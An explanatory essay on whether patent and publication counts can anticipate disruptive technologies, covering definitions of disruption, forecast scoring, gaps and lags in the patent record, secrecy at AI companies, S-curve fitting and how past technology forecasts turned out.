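# Can patent and publication trends anticipate disruptive technologies?

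## Disruptive technologies, research trends and what a forecast must show

Researchers, companies and governments have long tried to foresee new technologies using bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications by their numbers, citations, authors and words. If papers on a subject double every three years, or inventors begin to cite one patent unusually often, an analyst may conclude that something important is under way. In one ambitious attempt, from 2011 to 2017, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called FUSE, which searched English and Chinese papers and patents for signs of new technical fields. In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), one of whom had been the programme's founding manager, write that FUSE aimed to reduce technical surprise with forecasts two to five years ahead.

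A forecast based on patent and publication trends needs past data, and a technology that breaks with earlier work may have few or no patents and papers to count. Its first papers may be in another field under another name, or its inventor may have published nothing. Any such method therefore has to work around having the least data in the cases where a warning would be most useful.

Martinelli's *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?* lists what a patent application must contain: a description of the invention, an account of its novelty and usefulness, and the prior art, meaning earlier related work. Patent offices add dates and a technical class. A paper's entry in a database such as Scopus typically gives the title, authors, year, abstract and references. A document's references, or backward citations, are fixed at publication, while forward citations from later works accumulate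 over years. Neither patent nor publication records routinely show what a product costs or who buys it, and both reach analysts with delays and gaps.

### Paradigms and trajectories

The standard account of why technical progress is sometimes regular and sometimes not comes from the economist Giovanni Dosi. His *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) adapts the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that a scientific community works within a shared framework until a revolution replaces it. A technological paradigm is a shared pattern for solving a selected set of technical problems, using selected scientific principles and materials. It includes what engineers in a field regard as the problem, what they try first and what they count as a better result. A trajectory is the progress engineers make within a paradigm as they keep solving the same kind of problem by the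 same principles.

In microelectronics, for example, engineers have pursued ever smaller circuits through many generations of chips. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) also describes aircraft, where civil and military designs followed separate trajectories. Along each, the trade-offs between horsepower, take-off weight, cruising speed and range improved in straight lines on logarithmic scales.

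In *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, Cimoli and Dosi (1995) attribute orderly technical progress to learning that is local and cumulative. Engineers search close to the techniques they already use and build on earlier solutions. Cimoli and Dosi therefore expect the pattern to survive changes in prices and market conditions, but to break when the underlying body of knowledge changes. Past trends are thus a fair guide for forecasters while a technology stays on the same trajectory, but once a rival paradigm arrives, the old curve may describe the technology being displaced.

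According to the STEPS Centre's summary of his 1982 article, Dosi proposed no mathematical model for predicting new paradigms because he saw no predetermined outcome in the economic and institutional forces that select them. He also acknowledged that the parallel between science and technology might be tenuous.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether a wave of new products or patents marks a new paradigm or continues an old one. Martinelli studied telecommunications switches, the equipment that routes calls and data, using 6,214 patents from 1924 to 2003. She traced the chain of citations through which most of the knowledge in the network flowed, then read the patents along it to see which problems engineers were tackling and how. The industry had gone through seven generations of switches, but engineers used the same ways of solving problems across more than one generation, and Martinelli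 dated the emergence of a new paradigm to the mid-1990s.

### What "disruptive" means

The word "disruptive" has at least three meanings in this literature, and writers often switch between them. The best known is a claim about markets from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who began by studying the makers of disk drives. According to Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) in *Disruptive Innovation*, established firms led whenever an innovation improved capacity or recording density, which their customers already valued. Newcomers led when the innovation was a smaller, lighter and more rugged drive that offered no gain on those measures, and the established firms languished or failed.

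*What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) defines disruption as a process in which an entrant starts with customers whom established firms overlook, either at the cheap end of the market or among people who had bought nothing before, and then improves its product until mainstream customers switch. By this definition, Netflix disrupted the video-rental chain Blockbuster. Its rental-by-post service, launched in 1997, appealed to few of Blockbuster's customers, but streaming later won them over. Uber did not disrupt taxis, because it began with people who already took taxis and offered them something that many thought better. The paper calls this a sustaining innovation, a category that can include major technical breakthroughs. Disruption in this sense depends on how a product's market develops over years, so nobody could identify it from a patent on the day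 of filing.

A second meaning of disruption concerns citations. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, trace it to an older distinction between technological shifts that destroy the competence of existing firms and shifts that enhance it. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) thought the difference was a matter of degree and created a score for it, the CD index, which runs from -1 to 1. They reasoned that if later inventors cite a new patent and stop citing the patents it built on, the new one has displaced its predecessors. The index does not measure how much impact a patent has had. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, point out that a patent can score high on a few citations even though its field has barely noticed it.

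Engineers and forecasters also use "disruption" to mean a trend break, a jump in performance far beyond what the past trend implied. Suppose, as an invented example, that the energy a battery stores per kilogram has risen by 5 per cent a year for decades, and a new chemistry then doubles it in one year. At the old pace, doubling would have taken about fourteen years. Cimoli and Dosi's argument gives a reason to expect trend breaks when paradigms change, though a new paradigm can also perform well below the old one at first and overtake it slowly.

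The same product can be disruptive in one of these senses and not in another. Someone plotting disk drive capacity would have found the small drives below the trend line and taken them for a step backwards, just as the disruption Christensen described was starting. A forecast of "disruption" therefore has little content until the forecaster specifies what would count. The useful core of these meanings is that a disruptive technology displaces an existing approach rather than merely improving it.

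### Emerging technologies and the pull of growth

Much of the forecasting literature describes technologies as "emerging" rather than "disruptive". Li, Porter and Suominen (2017), in *Insights into Relationships between Disruptive Technology/Innovation and Emerging Technology*, found that research on emerging technology and research on disruptive technology are largely separate, even though both deal with the same inventions. From 2006 to 2015, they counted 354 publications that presented nanotechnology as emerging and 15 that presented it as disruptive. For big data, the figures were 10 and 7. They also asked whether a technology's degree of emergence could be used to forecast disruption, but left the question open.

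The most careful definition of the term comes from Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, who drew five attributes out of twelve earlier studies:

- radical novelty: the technology does its job by a different basic principle, or an old technology enters a domain where it is new
- relatively fast growth, compared with other technologies in the same domain, in such things as researchers, funding, papers, patents or products
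- coherence that persists over time, so that the technology has an identity of its own and a community working on it
- prominent impact on the economy and society, or at least on one domain
- uncertainty and ambiguity, because most of the impact still lies ahead and people do not yet agree on what the technology is for.

Only three of the twelve studies included growth in their definition, while nine included impact. Yet Rotolo and colleagues observe that growth is perhaps the attribute that bibliometric studies of past cases measure most often, and that most such studies treat rapid growth as a condition of emergence. Growth is easier to count than impact that has not happened yet.

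Ranking technologies by growth picks out those that have already become visible. In the life cycle that Rotolo and colleagues sketch, a technology begins in "pre-emergence", when its novelty is high, its boundaries are vague, several separate communities work on it, and growth is slow or has not begun. By the time papers and patents take off, the novelty is already fading. Rotolo and colleagues conclude that bibliometric indicators cannot capture the growth of technologies emerging at the time of the analysis, because papers and patents do not yet show it, and they suggest looking at funding data and other early traces. They also think that news articles, editorials and reviews by people in the field reveal more of a technology's present novelty than patent or paper data do.

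Klavans and colleagues group papers into research areas, which are clusters linked by citations and treated as communities working on one problem. They forecast each area's share of the world's papers three years ahead. An area shows exceptional growth if that later share implies a rise of more than 8 per cent a year since its peak, the year of its highest share up to the date of the forecast. Measuring from the peak excludes areas that are merely recovering from a dip. One of their examples grew by 14.8 per cent a year over the three years but does not qualify, because it grew by only 6.3 per cent a year from its peak. The measure cannot be applied to an area that has no papers yet, because there is no earlier share from which to calculate growth.

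Radical change can also occur without a break in the count. Rotolo and colleagues cite wireless communication, which began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, was then used to reach lighthouses that telegraph wires could not, and later carried voice and eventually data. Each use was radically new in its own domain, but a simple count of work on wireless would have shown no break between them.

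### Three achievements

People credit a method with foresight for quite different feats, and each feat calls for its own evidence.

Predicting continued growth means forecasting that a field with an existing literature will keep expanding. Later publication counts show whether the forecast was right, and the fair baseline is the assumption that fast-growing fields keep growing. Such a forecast can help a funding agency decide where to put money, but it requires no insight into anything new.

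Recognising an important item early means picking out a particular patent or paper soon after it appears, before it has the forward citations that would make its importance obvious. Dates matter most here, because flagging a patent one year after filing is useful if specialists needed five years to see its importance, but adds little if they saw it at once.

Naming a breakthrough before it has left any record is much harder to demonstrate. It takes a dated statement, specific enough to have been wrong, and a later invention that matches it. At that stage the invention has no papers of its own to count, but its parts may have records. Rotolo and colleagues note that most of the technologies in the smartphone already existed, and that the innovation lay in integrating them and designing new interfaces. In principle, an analyst could look for combinations that nobody has yet tried, but identifying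 a plausible combination falls far short of naming a breakthrough.

### Keeping score

A list of successes proves little for any of the three achievements, because it leaves out the false alarms and the misses. Take 100 research areas, of which 2 will take off in the next three years. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the predicted event happens, is 2 per cent. A forecaster flags 3 areas. One takes off, two do not, and the forecaster has missed the other area that does. Precision is the share of flagged cases that prove right, and recall is the share of real cases that the forecaster flagged:

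- precision = 1 / (1 + 2) = 33 per cent
- recall = 1 / (1 + 1) = 50 per cent.

The critical success index (CSI), which weather forecasters use for rare events, combines precision and recall. It divides correct flags by the sum of correct flags, false flags and missed cases, here 1 / (1 + 2 + 1), or 25 per cent. It can also be calculated from precision and recall alone, since 1/CSI = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, which here is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The CSI is therefore never higher than the lower of the two.

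It leaves out the 96 areas that the forecaster correctly did not flag, because counting them would make flagging nothing look like the better forecast. The forecaster would be right about 97 areas in 100, while someone who flagged nothing would be right about 98.

The example matches the minimum standard that the people running FUSE set for lists of technical terms after consulting prospective users. At least a third of the terms on a list should become prominent, and the list should include at least half of all the terms that do. Klavans and colleagues translate this into a CSI of 25 per cent, which they describe as somewhat better than forecasters commonly achieve for extreme weather three days ahead.

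That number is hard to interpret without the base rate. If 2 areas in 100 take off, random flagging would give a precision of about 2 per cent, so 33 per cent is a real accomplishment. If 25 areas in 100 took off, a forecaster could flag all 100 and get a precision of 25 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and a CSI of 25 per cent, which would meet the CSI benchmark without any skill. Breakthroughs are very rare. Ashouri and colleagues call paradigm-shifting discoveries a "tail phenomenon", and when events are that rare, even a small rate of false flags can make precision very low. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 research areas hold a breakthrough, and that a method catches all 10 while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the rest. It produces about 1,000 false flags, so its precision is about 1 per cent.

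A good score can also result from information leakage, in which data from after the forecast date enter the forecast or the test. This happens easily when researchers test a method on the past. Klavans and colleagues found it in their own 2019 map of science, which sorted papers from 2010 into research areas using 69 million references and 39 million later citations that were not available in 2010. They estimate that the effect is small, with under 1 per cent of papers changing area each year as citations accrue, but they still separate forecasts for years before a map was built from forecasts for years after it, and trust the later ones more. Database updates also cause leakage. Their first map held about 2.17 million papers from 2012, and by 2018 updates had raised that to 2.42 million, so a test run on today's Scopus uses papers that an analyst at the time would not have found there.

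A study can also rely on hindsight when choosing its cases. Klavans and colleagues found more than 25,000 documents in Scopus whose abstracts mention "emerging technology", and judge that the vast majority are case studies that declare a technology emerging and then describe it. Someone who examines the early papers behind a known success already knows which field and terms to search. Such a study cannot measure precision, because it leaves out the technologies that looked just as promising and came to nothing.

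## What gets into the patent and publication record

A forecast can be wrong because its data are incomplete, whatever method it uses. An invention appears in a database only if somebody files for a patent on it or publishes it, and then only after a delay.

### From the laboratory to the database

Inventors usually have to file for a patent before publishing, because in most countries an earlier publication can destroy the novelty a patent requires. According to *Patent Citation Analysis and Its Value in Research Evaluation* (van Raan, 2017), patent offices mostly publish applications 18 months after filing, and a substantial number are never published. A count made in December 2026 therefore covers filings only up to about June 2025. For a programme like FUSE, which was meant to give two to five years' warning, that delay alone would use up 30 to 75 per cent of that time.

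Counting only granted patents lowers the totals for recent years even more, because examiners have not yet decided on many recent applications. For this reason Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, treated the last years of their US patent data as unreliable. An analyst who includes those years may see an apparent decline in a field that is still growing.

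Peer review can delay a paper by months or even years, according to Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face, quoted by the Chinese science journalist 许 (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Authors can avoid most of that wait by posting a preprint, a version made public before review, but this helps a forecaster only if the database covers preprints.

Indexing adds a further lag. The Scopus updates described earlier raised the count for 2012 by about 12 per cent, long after that year had ended. Such additions are also uneven across fields, because a database often adds a whole journal at once. Järvenpää and colleagues warn that some apparent growth in a field comes from journals newly added to the Science Citation Index, a large database of journal articles. That index also made abstracts and keywords searchable only from 1991, so a search that includes them could show a jump in that year even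 if the research had not changed.

The link from science to technology is slower still, and patent citations often do not show it. Van Raan reports that in nanotechnology three to four years pass between a paper and the patent that cites it, while in some fields the lag exceeds 20 years. Patents cite only about 3 to 4 per cent of the papers in the main databases, although the share is around 15 per cent for papers co-written by universities and companies. Examiners, rather than inventors, add 63 per cent of the citations in an average patent.

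### Do papers appear before patents?

If these delays followed a regular order, activity in one database would predict activity in the next. Watts and Porter proposed such an order in their "technology life cycle indicators", in which a technology appears first in the Science Citation Index, then in the engineering database Compendex, then in US patents and finally in newspapers. Järvenpää and colleagues tested this on three technologies by finding the first year each database held an item with the technology's name in its title.

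| Technology | Science Citation Index | Compendex | US patents | English-language news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser cladding | 1980 | 1981 | 1993 | 2006 |
| Biodiesel | 1992 | 1992 | 1995 | 1992 |
| Blue LED | 1975 | 1976 | 1988 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding, a way of coating metal surfaces, followed the proposed order. Biodiesel first appeared in newspapers and journals in the same year, and the blue light-emitting diode (LED) made the news five years before it appeared in a patent title. Järvenpää and colleagues suggest that the order may hold where science creates the opportunity, as with laser cladding. Biodiesel relied on conventional techniques, adopted mainly by farming organisations.

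Papers came before patents in all three cases, but the gap was 3 years for biodiesel and 13 for the other two, which is too irregular for dating anything. The first paper was also a poor guide to when the technology would work. Researchers were publishing on blue LEDs in 1975, which showed that people wanted one, but they did not achieve the necessary crystal quality until 1986, and the version that made the device famous dates from 1993.

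Järvenpää and colleagues studied only three technologies, and chose ones whose names were unambiguous and in use throughout their development. That ruled out technologies like Bluetooth, which got its name at a particular moment. A forecaster searching for a technology that has no name yet faces a harder task. The patent dates may also be later than the true ones, since a patent for a blue LED need not mention one in its title.

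### Inventions that nobody patents

To find out how much a patent database misses, a researcher needs a list of innovations compiled without regard to patents. *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser 2007) uses the catalogues of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century world's fairs. Its data cover 7,219 British and American exhibits, including all 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits at the Crystal Palace in London in 1851. British catalogue entries noted patents, and Moser matched American exhibitors' names and inventions to US patent records. Inventors had patented 11 per cent of the British exhibits and 15 per cent of the American ones. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser 2012), which covers more than 8,000 exhibits, again puts the unpatented share of British exhibits in 1851 at 89 per cent.

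The rates differed enormously by industry. Among British exhibits they ran from 5 per cent in chemicals to 30 per cent in manufacturing machinery, and among American ones from nothing in chemicals to 40 per cent in machinery. Moser's explanation is that inventors compare patents with secrecy. In simplified form, an inventor patents if

(share of profit kept with a patent − share kept with secrecy) × total expected profit > cost of the patent.

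A rival could copy a sewing machine by taking it apart, as Isaac Singer did in 11 days in 1850. Dyes resisted analysis, so dyers could rely on secrecy and gained little from a patent. The formula also implies that the gap between industries widens as inventions become more valuable, because the profit multiplies the difference in the brackets. Moser found this pattern among prize-winning British exhibits. Patents covered 47 per cent of prize-winning manufacturing machines and 30 per cent of all such machines, but only 8 per cent of prize-winning chemicals and 5 per cent of all chemicals. A patent count restricted to important inventions would therefore still have missed most of those in chemicals.

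*Reassessing patent propensity* (Fontana, Nuvolari and colleagues, 2013) examined how often modern products were patented, using the R&D 100 awards, which a trade magazine gives each year to about 100 new products that its jury thinks technologically significant. For 2,802 winners from 1977 to 2004, the study searched for matching US patents granted within three years before or after the award, comparing the names of inventors and organisations and the descriptions. A patent on a single component was enough, and doubtful cases counted as matches. The study found patents for 269 winners, or 9.6 per cent (a table in the same article gives 255). For products developed by companies alone, the rate was about 13 per cent. Later patents cited the winners' patents 12.9 times on average, against 8.5 for comparable patents picked at random, which indicates that the winners were not minor products.

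The blog Patent Progress argues that the implied figure of 91 per cent unpatented is probably too high. Organisations apply for the award and win only prestige, which may attract inventors less interested in commerce, and a search by company name misses patents transferred to the company too late for its name to appear on the front page. The three-year window can also miss patents, as Fontana and colleagues acknowledge. The awards also included few drugs, and drug makers patent heavily.

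Other methods give much higher rates. In a survey of large US firms for 1981 to 1983, which Fontana and colleagues cite, Mansfield found that companies patented about 84 per cent of their patentable inventions in industries where patents worked well, and about 66 per cent elsewhere. Much of the gap between these figures and 9.6 per cent comes from the denominator, since Mansfield excluded inventions that could not be patented. He also relied on firms' reports of their own conduct. Historians who use exhibition data disagree as well. Thomson found that 60 per cent of exhibitors at the New York fair of 1853 displayed patented inventions. Forecasters therefore cannot correct a patent count with a standard multiplier, though none of these estimates supports treating patents as a complete list of inventions.

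### Secrecy at AI companies

Current AI research shows how much can happen outside the databases. The metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues looked for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than a billion dollars, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author. 许 reports that more than half of the companies had none. Together the unicorns produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40 per cent of the citations to the whole set, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. These figures show that the companies publish little, but not that they publish less than before. They also leave out the blog posts and technical reports in which many AI companies announce their work.

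Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, gives a reason close to Moser's. Drug companies can publish a finding and still have patent protection, but AI companies often gain little by disclosure. Another researcher, Mohamed Abdalla, points to Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented aspects of the architecture, but nobody paid to use them.

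Some results become public in forms that bibliometric databases do not collect. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding open problem, that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. Hammersley (2026) notes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* that he announced it in a tweet, not a preprint. In other cases companies withhold the substance of their results. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a weekly Japanese news digest, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose the methods or the dates of discovery. Outsiders could see, however, that both companies had moved up the replacement of their own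 encryption from some years away to the first half of 2027.

Outside evaluators face the same limits. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted this control because they feared for their trade secrets. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

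The companies hold back the material that would be most useful to a competitor, which is likely to be the most useful to a forecaster too. This is worse for a forecaster than losing documents at random, which would thin the record evenly and leave its trends intact.

### Counts that move for other reasons

Patent counts can also change when the rate of invention does not, and sometimes the two move in opposite directions. Donges and Selgert (2022) studied territories that came under a stricter patent law after Prussia annexed them in the nineteenth century. Because the Prussian rules demanded more novelty, the number of new patents dropped significantly, but the number of exhibits at world's fairs, which they use as a sign of unpatented innovation, rose.

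Patent laws can also change which industries inventors work in. According to *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, which compares countries at the fairs of 1851 and 1876, inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on fields where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments.

Järvenpää and colleagues note that companies may delay patent filings until a more favourable policy takes effect, which produces a surge on the day the rules change. Companies also file for reasons unconnected with a product. Some want to block competitors, and Fontana and colleagues point out that semiconductor firms collect patents as bargaining chips to use with one another.

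It is unclear whether cheaper filing inflates the patent count. In 1851 a British patent cost up to $37,000 in fees (in 2000 dollars) and an American one $618, yet 11 per cent of British exhibits and 15 per cent of American ones were patented. Moser concludes that cost had a limited effect. But exhibition data cover only real products, so they cannot detect patent applications with no worthwhile invention behind them, and government subsidies for filing may lead to more of those.

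Language coverage has a similar effect on papers. A database that indexes mostly English-language journals undercounts fields whose researchers write in Chinese or Japanese, and those fields appear to boom when it adds their journals. The growth of AI-written papers and patent applications in 2025 and 2026 causes the same problem on a larger scale, because a language model makes it easier to turn one idea into several documents. Measuring each field's share of all papers, as Klavans and colleagues do, corrects for inflation that is equal across fields, but not for differences in how fast fields adopt the tools. If two fields publish 1,000 papers each, and AI drafting adds 100 to one and 400 to the other, the second field's share rises from 50 to 56 per cent with no additional research.

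### When a stable bias is harmless

Analysts know that patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but Fontana and colleagues complain that most use them anyway for want of something better. A reasonable defence of this practice is that if inventors in a field always patent the same share of their innovations, patents grow exactly as fast as innovations do, however small that share is.

If the share of innovations that get patented in each field stays constant, patent counts can be used to compare the fields' growth but not their size. At the patenting rates Moser found for Britain in 1851, 100 patents would represent 2,000 innovations in chemicals but only about 333 in manufacturing machinery, so a ranking of the two fields by patent count would be badly wrong.

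There is some evidence that the share of innovations that are patented is stable over time. Fontana and colleagues found that the patented share of R&D 100 winners fluctuated around 10 per cent from 1977 to 2004, and a statistical test detected no break in the series. But Asian applicants, most of them Japanese companies, patented 25 per cent of their winning products, while American applicants patented 8 per cent, so a field could gain patents simply because its leading firms were now in Japan.

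Chemistry shows more clearly that the bias can change over time. In 1851 none of the American chemical exhibits had a patent. The share was 16 per cent at the Chicago fair of 1893 and 18 per cent at San Francisco in 1915. These later samples are small, at 63 and 90 exhibits, of which roughly 10 and 16 were patented, but Moser argues that the matching method probably understates the rise. A plausible explanation is that advances in chemical analysis, above all the periodic table of 1869, made it easier for rivals to work out how a product was made, so secrecy gave less protection.

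Here a change in the underlying science altered the inventors' reasons for patenting, and a new technological paradigm could do the same. In an invented example, if the number of innovations in a field stays constant while the patented share rises from 5 to 15 per cent over ten years, patents triple. They grow by nearly 12 per cent a year, well above the 8 per cent that Klavans and colleagues require for exceptional growth in a research area. If instead innovations triple while the patented share falls from 15 to 5 per cent, the patent count stays flat. Counts of papers would similarly understate growth in AI research if AI companies stopped publishing.

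An analyst can check for such a shift by comparing patents with an independent list of innovations, as Moser and Fontana et al. did. But the R&D 100 awards go to products already available for sale or licence in the preceding year, so this check comes too late to give early warning.

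## Extending growth curves, and how such forecasts have turned out

Even a complete count of patents or papers describes only the past. To forecast from it, analysts often assume that the literature on a technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly while a few groups work on the subject, quickly once others join, and slowly again as the worthwhile problems run out. If they can tell how far along the curve a technology is, they can estimate how much growth is left.

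### From a search to a maturity score

The work begins with a database query that combines technical terms, patent classes or both. The analyst discards documents that match the query but concern something else, counts the rest by year, and leaves out the latest years, which are still incomplete. Adding up the yearly counts gives N(t), the total number of documents by year t. The analyst then looks for the logistic curve that best fits these totals:

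N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, the total that the literature will eventually reach. The midpoint, t0, is the year in which the total is half of K and growth is fastest. The pace of growth depends on r. With r = 0.5, a young literature grows by about 65 per cent a year. The formula follows from the assumption that new documents appear in proportion to the number that already exist, and that this effect weakens as the total approaches K. A computer searches for the values of K, r and t0 that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the counts.

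Maturity is then N(t)/K. By a common convention, a technology is emerging below 10 per cent, growing from 10 to 50, mature from 50 to 90 and saturated above 90. Suppose the best fit is K = 1,000, r = 0.5 and t0 = 10. In year 10 the technology has 500 documents and a maturity of 50 per cent, and it will reach 90 per cent ln(9)/r = 4.4 years later. A company might therefore decide that it is too late to enter the field.

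Tsesmelis, Dolamic and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies and Leading Companies using Network Dynamics of Patent Clusters*, see the method's sound mathematical foundation as a clear advantage. They write that the fitted formula shows a technology's present maturity and its remaining potential. The formula can show these only if there is enough data to determine K, the curve's upper limit.

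The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. The logistic curve grows fastest at 50 per cent of its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, a common alternative, does so at 37 per cent. If growth peaks when a literature has 1,000 documents, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 2,000 and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of about 2,700.

### Why early counts do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose the literatures of two technologies both grow with r = 0.5. One has a ceiling of 1,000 documents and a midpoint in year 10, and the other has a ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint in year 14.6.

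| Year | Total if K = 1,000, t0 = 10 | Total if K = 10,000, t0 = 14.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 47 | 50 |
| 6 | 119 | 134 |
| 8 | 269 | 356 |
| 10 | 500 | 911 |
| 20 | 993 | 9,370 |

In year 4, an analyst would have to choose between ceilings that differ tenfold based on a gap of two or three documents, though chance alone can easily move a count of about 50 by seven in either direction. By year 8 the two totals are clearly different, but the smaller technology has already passed a quarter of its ceiling.

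The reason is in the formula. Early on, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

N(t) ≈ K exp(−r t0) × exp(rt).

We can estimate the growth rate r and the product K exp(−r t0) from the early counts, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint t0 separately. A curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint ln(10)/r = 4.6 years later has the same product, so its early counts are almost the same.

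The ceiling of a logistic curve can be estimated only from how far growth has fallen below a pure exponential. The fractional shortfall is exactly N/K, the literature's current size divided by its ceiling, so a literature at 10 per cent of its ceiling is 10 per cent below the exponential path. Scopus was missing about the same share of 2012 papers when Klavans and colleagues made their first map. At that stage an analyst could confuse slow indexing with the bend in an S-curve.

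Some analysts use more than the counts. Tsesmelis and colleagues, for example, mention a study that used expert interviews in fitting growth curves to patents on hybrid cars and fuel cells. That may be sensible, but where experts estimate the curve's upper limit, the most important number in the forecast is based on their opinion.

Even a well-fitted curve forecasts the number of documents, not the arrival of products. *How to predict the development of breakthrough technologies*, a Delft master's thesis (Verkruijsse, 2010), compared database activity with the histories of 14 breakthrough materials and medicines, including nylon and the polio vaccine. It divided each history by the dates of invention, market introduction and the start of large-scale production. In about half the cases, the pattern of stories in Google News matched the technology's history. Scientific and market activity rose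 in parallel, so a peak in papers did not reliably predict the next commercial stage. These findings are preliminary because the thesis covered only 14 cases and its searches were noisy.

### Fuel cells, food safety and optical discs

Daim and colleagues (2006) is a standard reference for forecasting with growth curves. According to Tsesmelis and colleagues, it applied bibliometrics, US patent analysis and S-curves to fuel cells, food safety and optical storage, with a different set of methods for each. Twenty years later, we can compare forecasts that Daim and others made from similar data in the same period with what happened to these technologies.

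Daim and Jordan (2008), in *A foresight based on scientific indicators*, searched patents on fuel cells, which generate electricity from a fuel such as hydrogen or methanol, and on lithium batteries. They looked at which countries were filing the patents and estimated how quickly each technology was turning over. They concluded that fuel cells promised to replace the lithium batteries in laptops, but as of 2026 laptops still run on lithium batteries.

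The patents came from real research, but the products found few buyers. According to *Analyzing the Direct Methanol Fuel Cell technology in portable applications*, manufacturers shipped about 9,000 portable units in 2008, negligible beside the laptop market, after decades of development, often with clear commercial expectations. Interest in the method still continued. Chen, Chen and Lee (2011), in *Technology forecasting and patent strategy of hydrogen energy and fuel cell technologies*, fitted logistic curves to several types of fuel cell and used them to recommend when and what to patent.

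Decades of patent data have not settled how large the fuel-cell market will become. *Fuel cells*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, counts more than 30,000 fuel-cell inventions from 1985 to 2020, but forecasts in the market studies it reviews range from just under $2 billion to $87 billion in annual sales in 2030.

Patent data did better at predicting which of two vehicle technologies would advance faster. *Patent-based technology forecasting* (2016) used text mining to collect worldwide patents from 1990 to 2010 and concluded that electric vehicles would develop more quickly than hydrogen ones. Battery cars now sell in large numbers, while hydrogen cars remain rare. But mass-produced electric cars had been on sale for about five years when the forecast appeared, so it confirmed a lead already visible in the market.

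Forecasts about food safety are harder to check because many techniques serve that purpose, and growth in the literature does not show which of them food companies will adopt.

Optical storage is the clearest case of displacement. In 2006 two high-capacity discs, Sony's Blu-ray and Toshiba's HD DVD, went on sale. That July, CDRinfo's *Blu-ray and HD DVD Markets to Exceed $28 Billion by 2010* (2006) reported a consulting firm's forecast that players, games consoles, computer drives and discs for the new formats would bring in more than $28 billion in 2010. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD in 2008, according to EBSCO's history of the technology, but Blu-ray still had to compete with downloads, streaming, flash drives and cloud storage. StorageNewsletter carried a forecast by the research firm In-Stat that annual retail DVD sales would fall by $4.6 billion between 2009 and 2014, while paid downloads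 and streaming would grow from $2.3 billion to $6.3 billion. Around 2012, Laser Focus World's *Can new techniques continue to densify optical data storage capacity?* forecast that sales of the lasers used in disc players would keep falling, partly because people were moving to flash drives and cloud storage. In 2026 most people stream their films and keep their files on flash memory or remote servers.

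An S-curve fitted to optical-disc patents would have predicted an end to growth, because every S-curve flattens, but it could not have identified flash memory and streaming as the causes. Flash memory belongs to semiconductor research and streaming depends on fast networks, so a search for optical storage would have left out most of the relevant documents. The model also treats the upper limit, K, as fixed, although a new rival technology can lower it at any time.

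One remedy is to forecast competing technologies side by side. *Forecasting the future of data storage* did this for hard disks and flash memory, using yearly papers, cumulative patents, the median age of the patents and a growth curve. But an analyst has to know which rivals to include, and in 2006 a comparison of storage devices alone would have missed video streaming.

### Scored collections of forecasts

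Scoring a whole collection of old forecasts is a fairer test than looking at a handful of chosen cases. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 statements from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

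| Study | Forecast horizon | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | average rating of "okay" or better from eight judges | about 45 per cent |
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 years | event within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year | 38 to 39 per cent |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | the same | 14 per cent |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | technology ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76 per cent |

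Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Albright's judges rated each forecast separately on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that came true to 5 for an absurd one. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he grants that their book is ambiguous about how far it was meant to predict anything.

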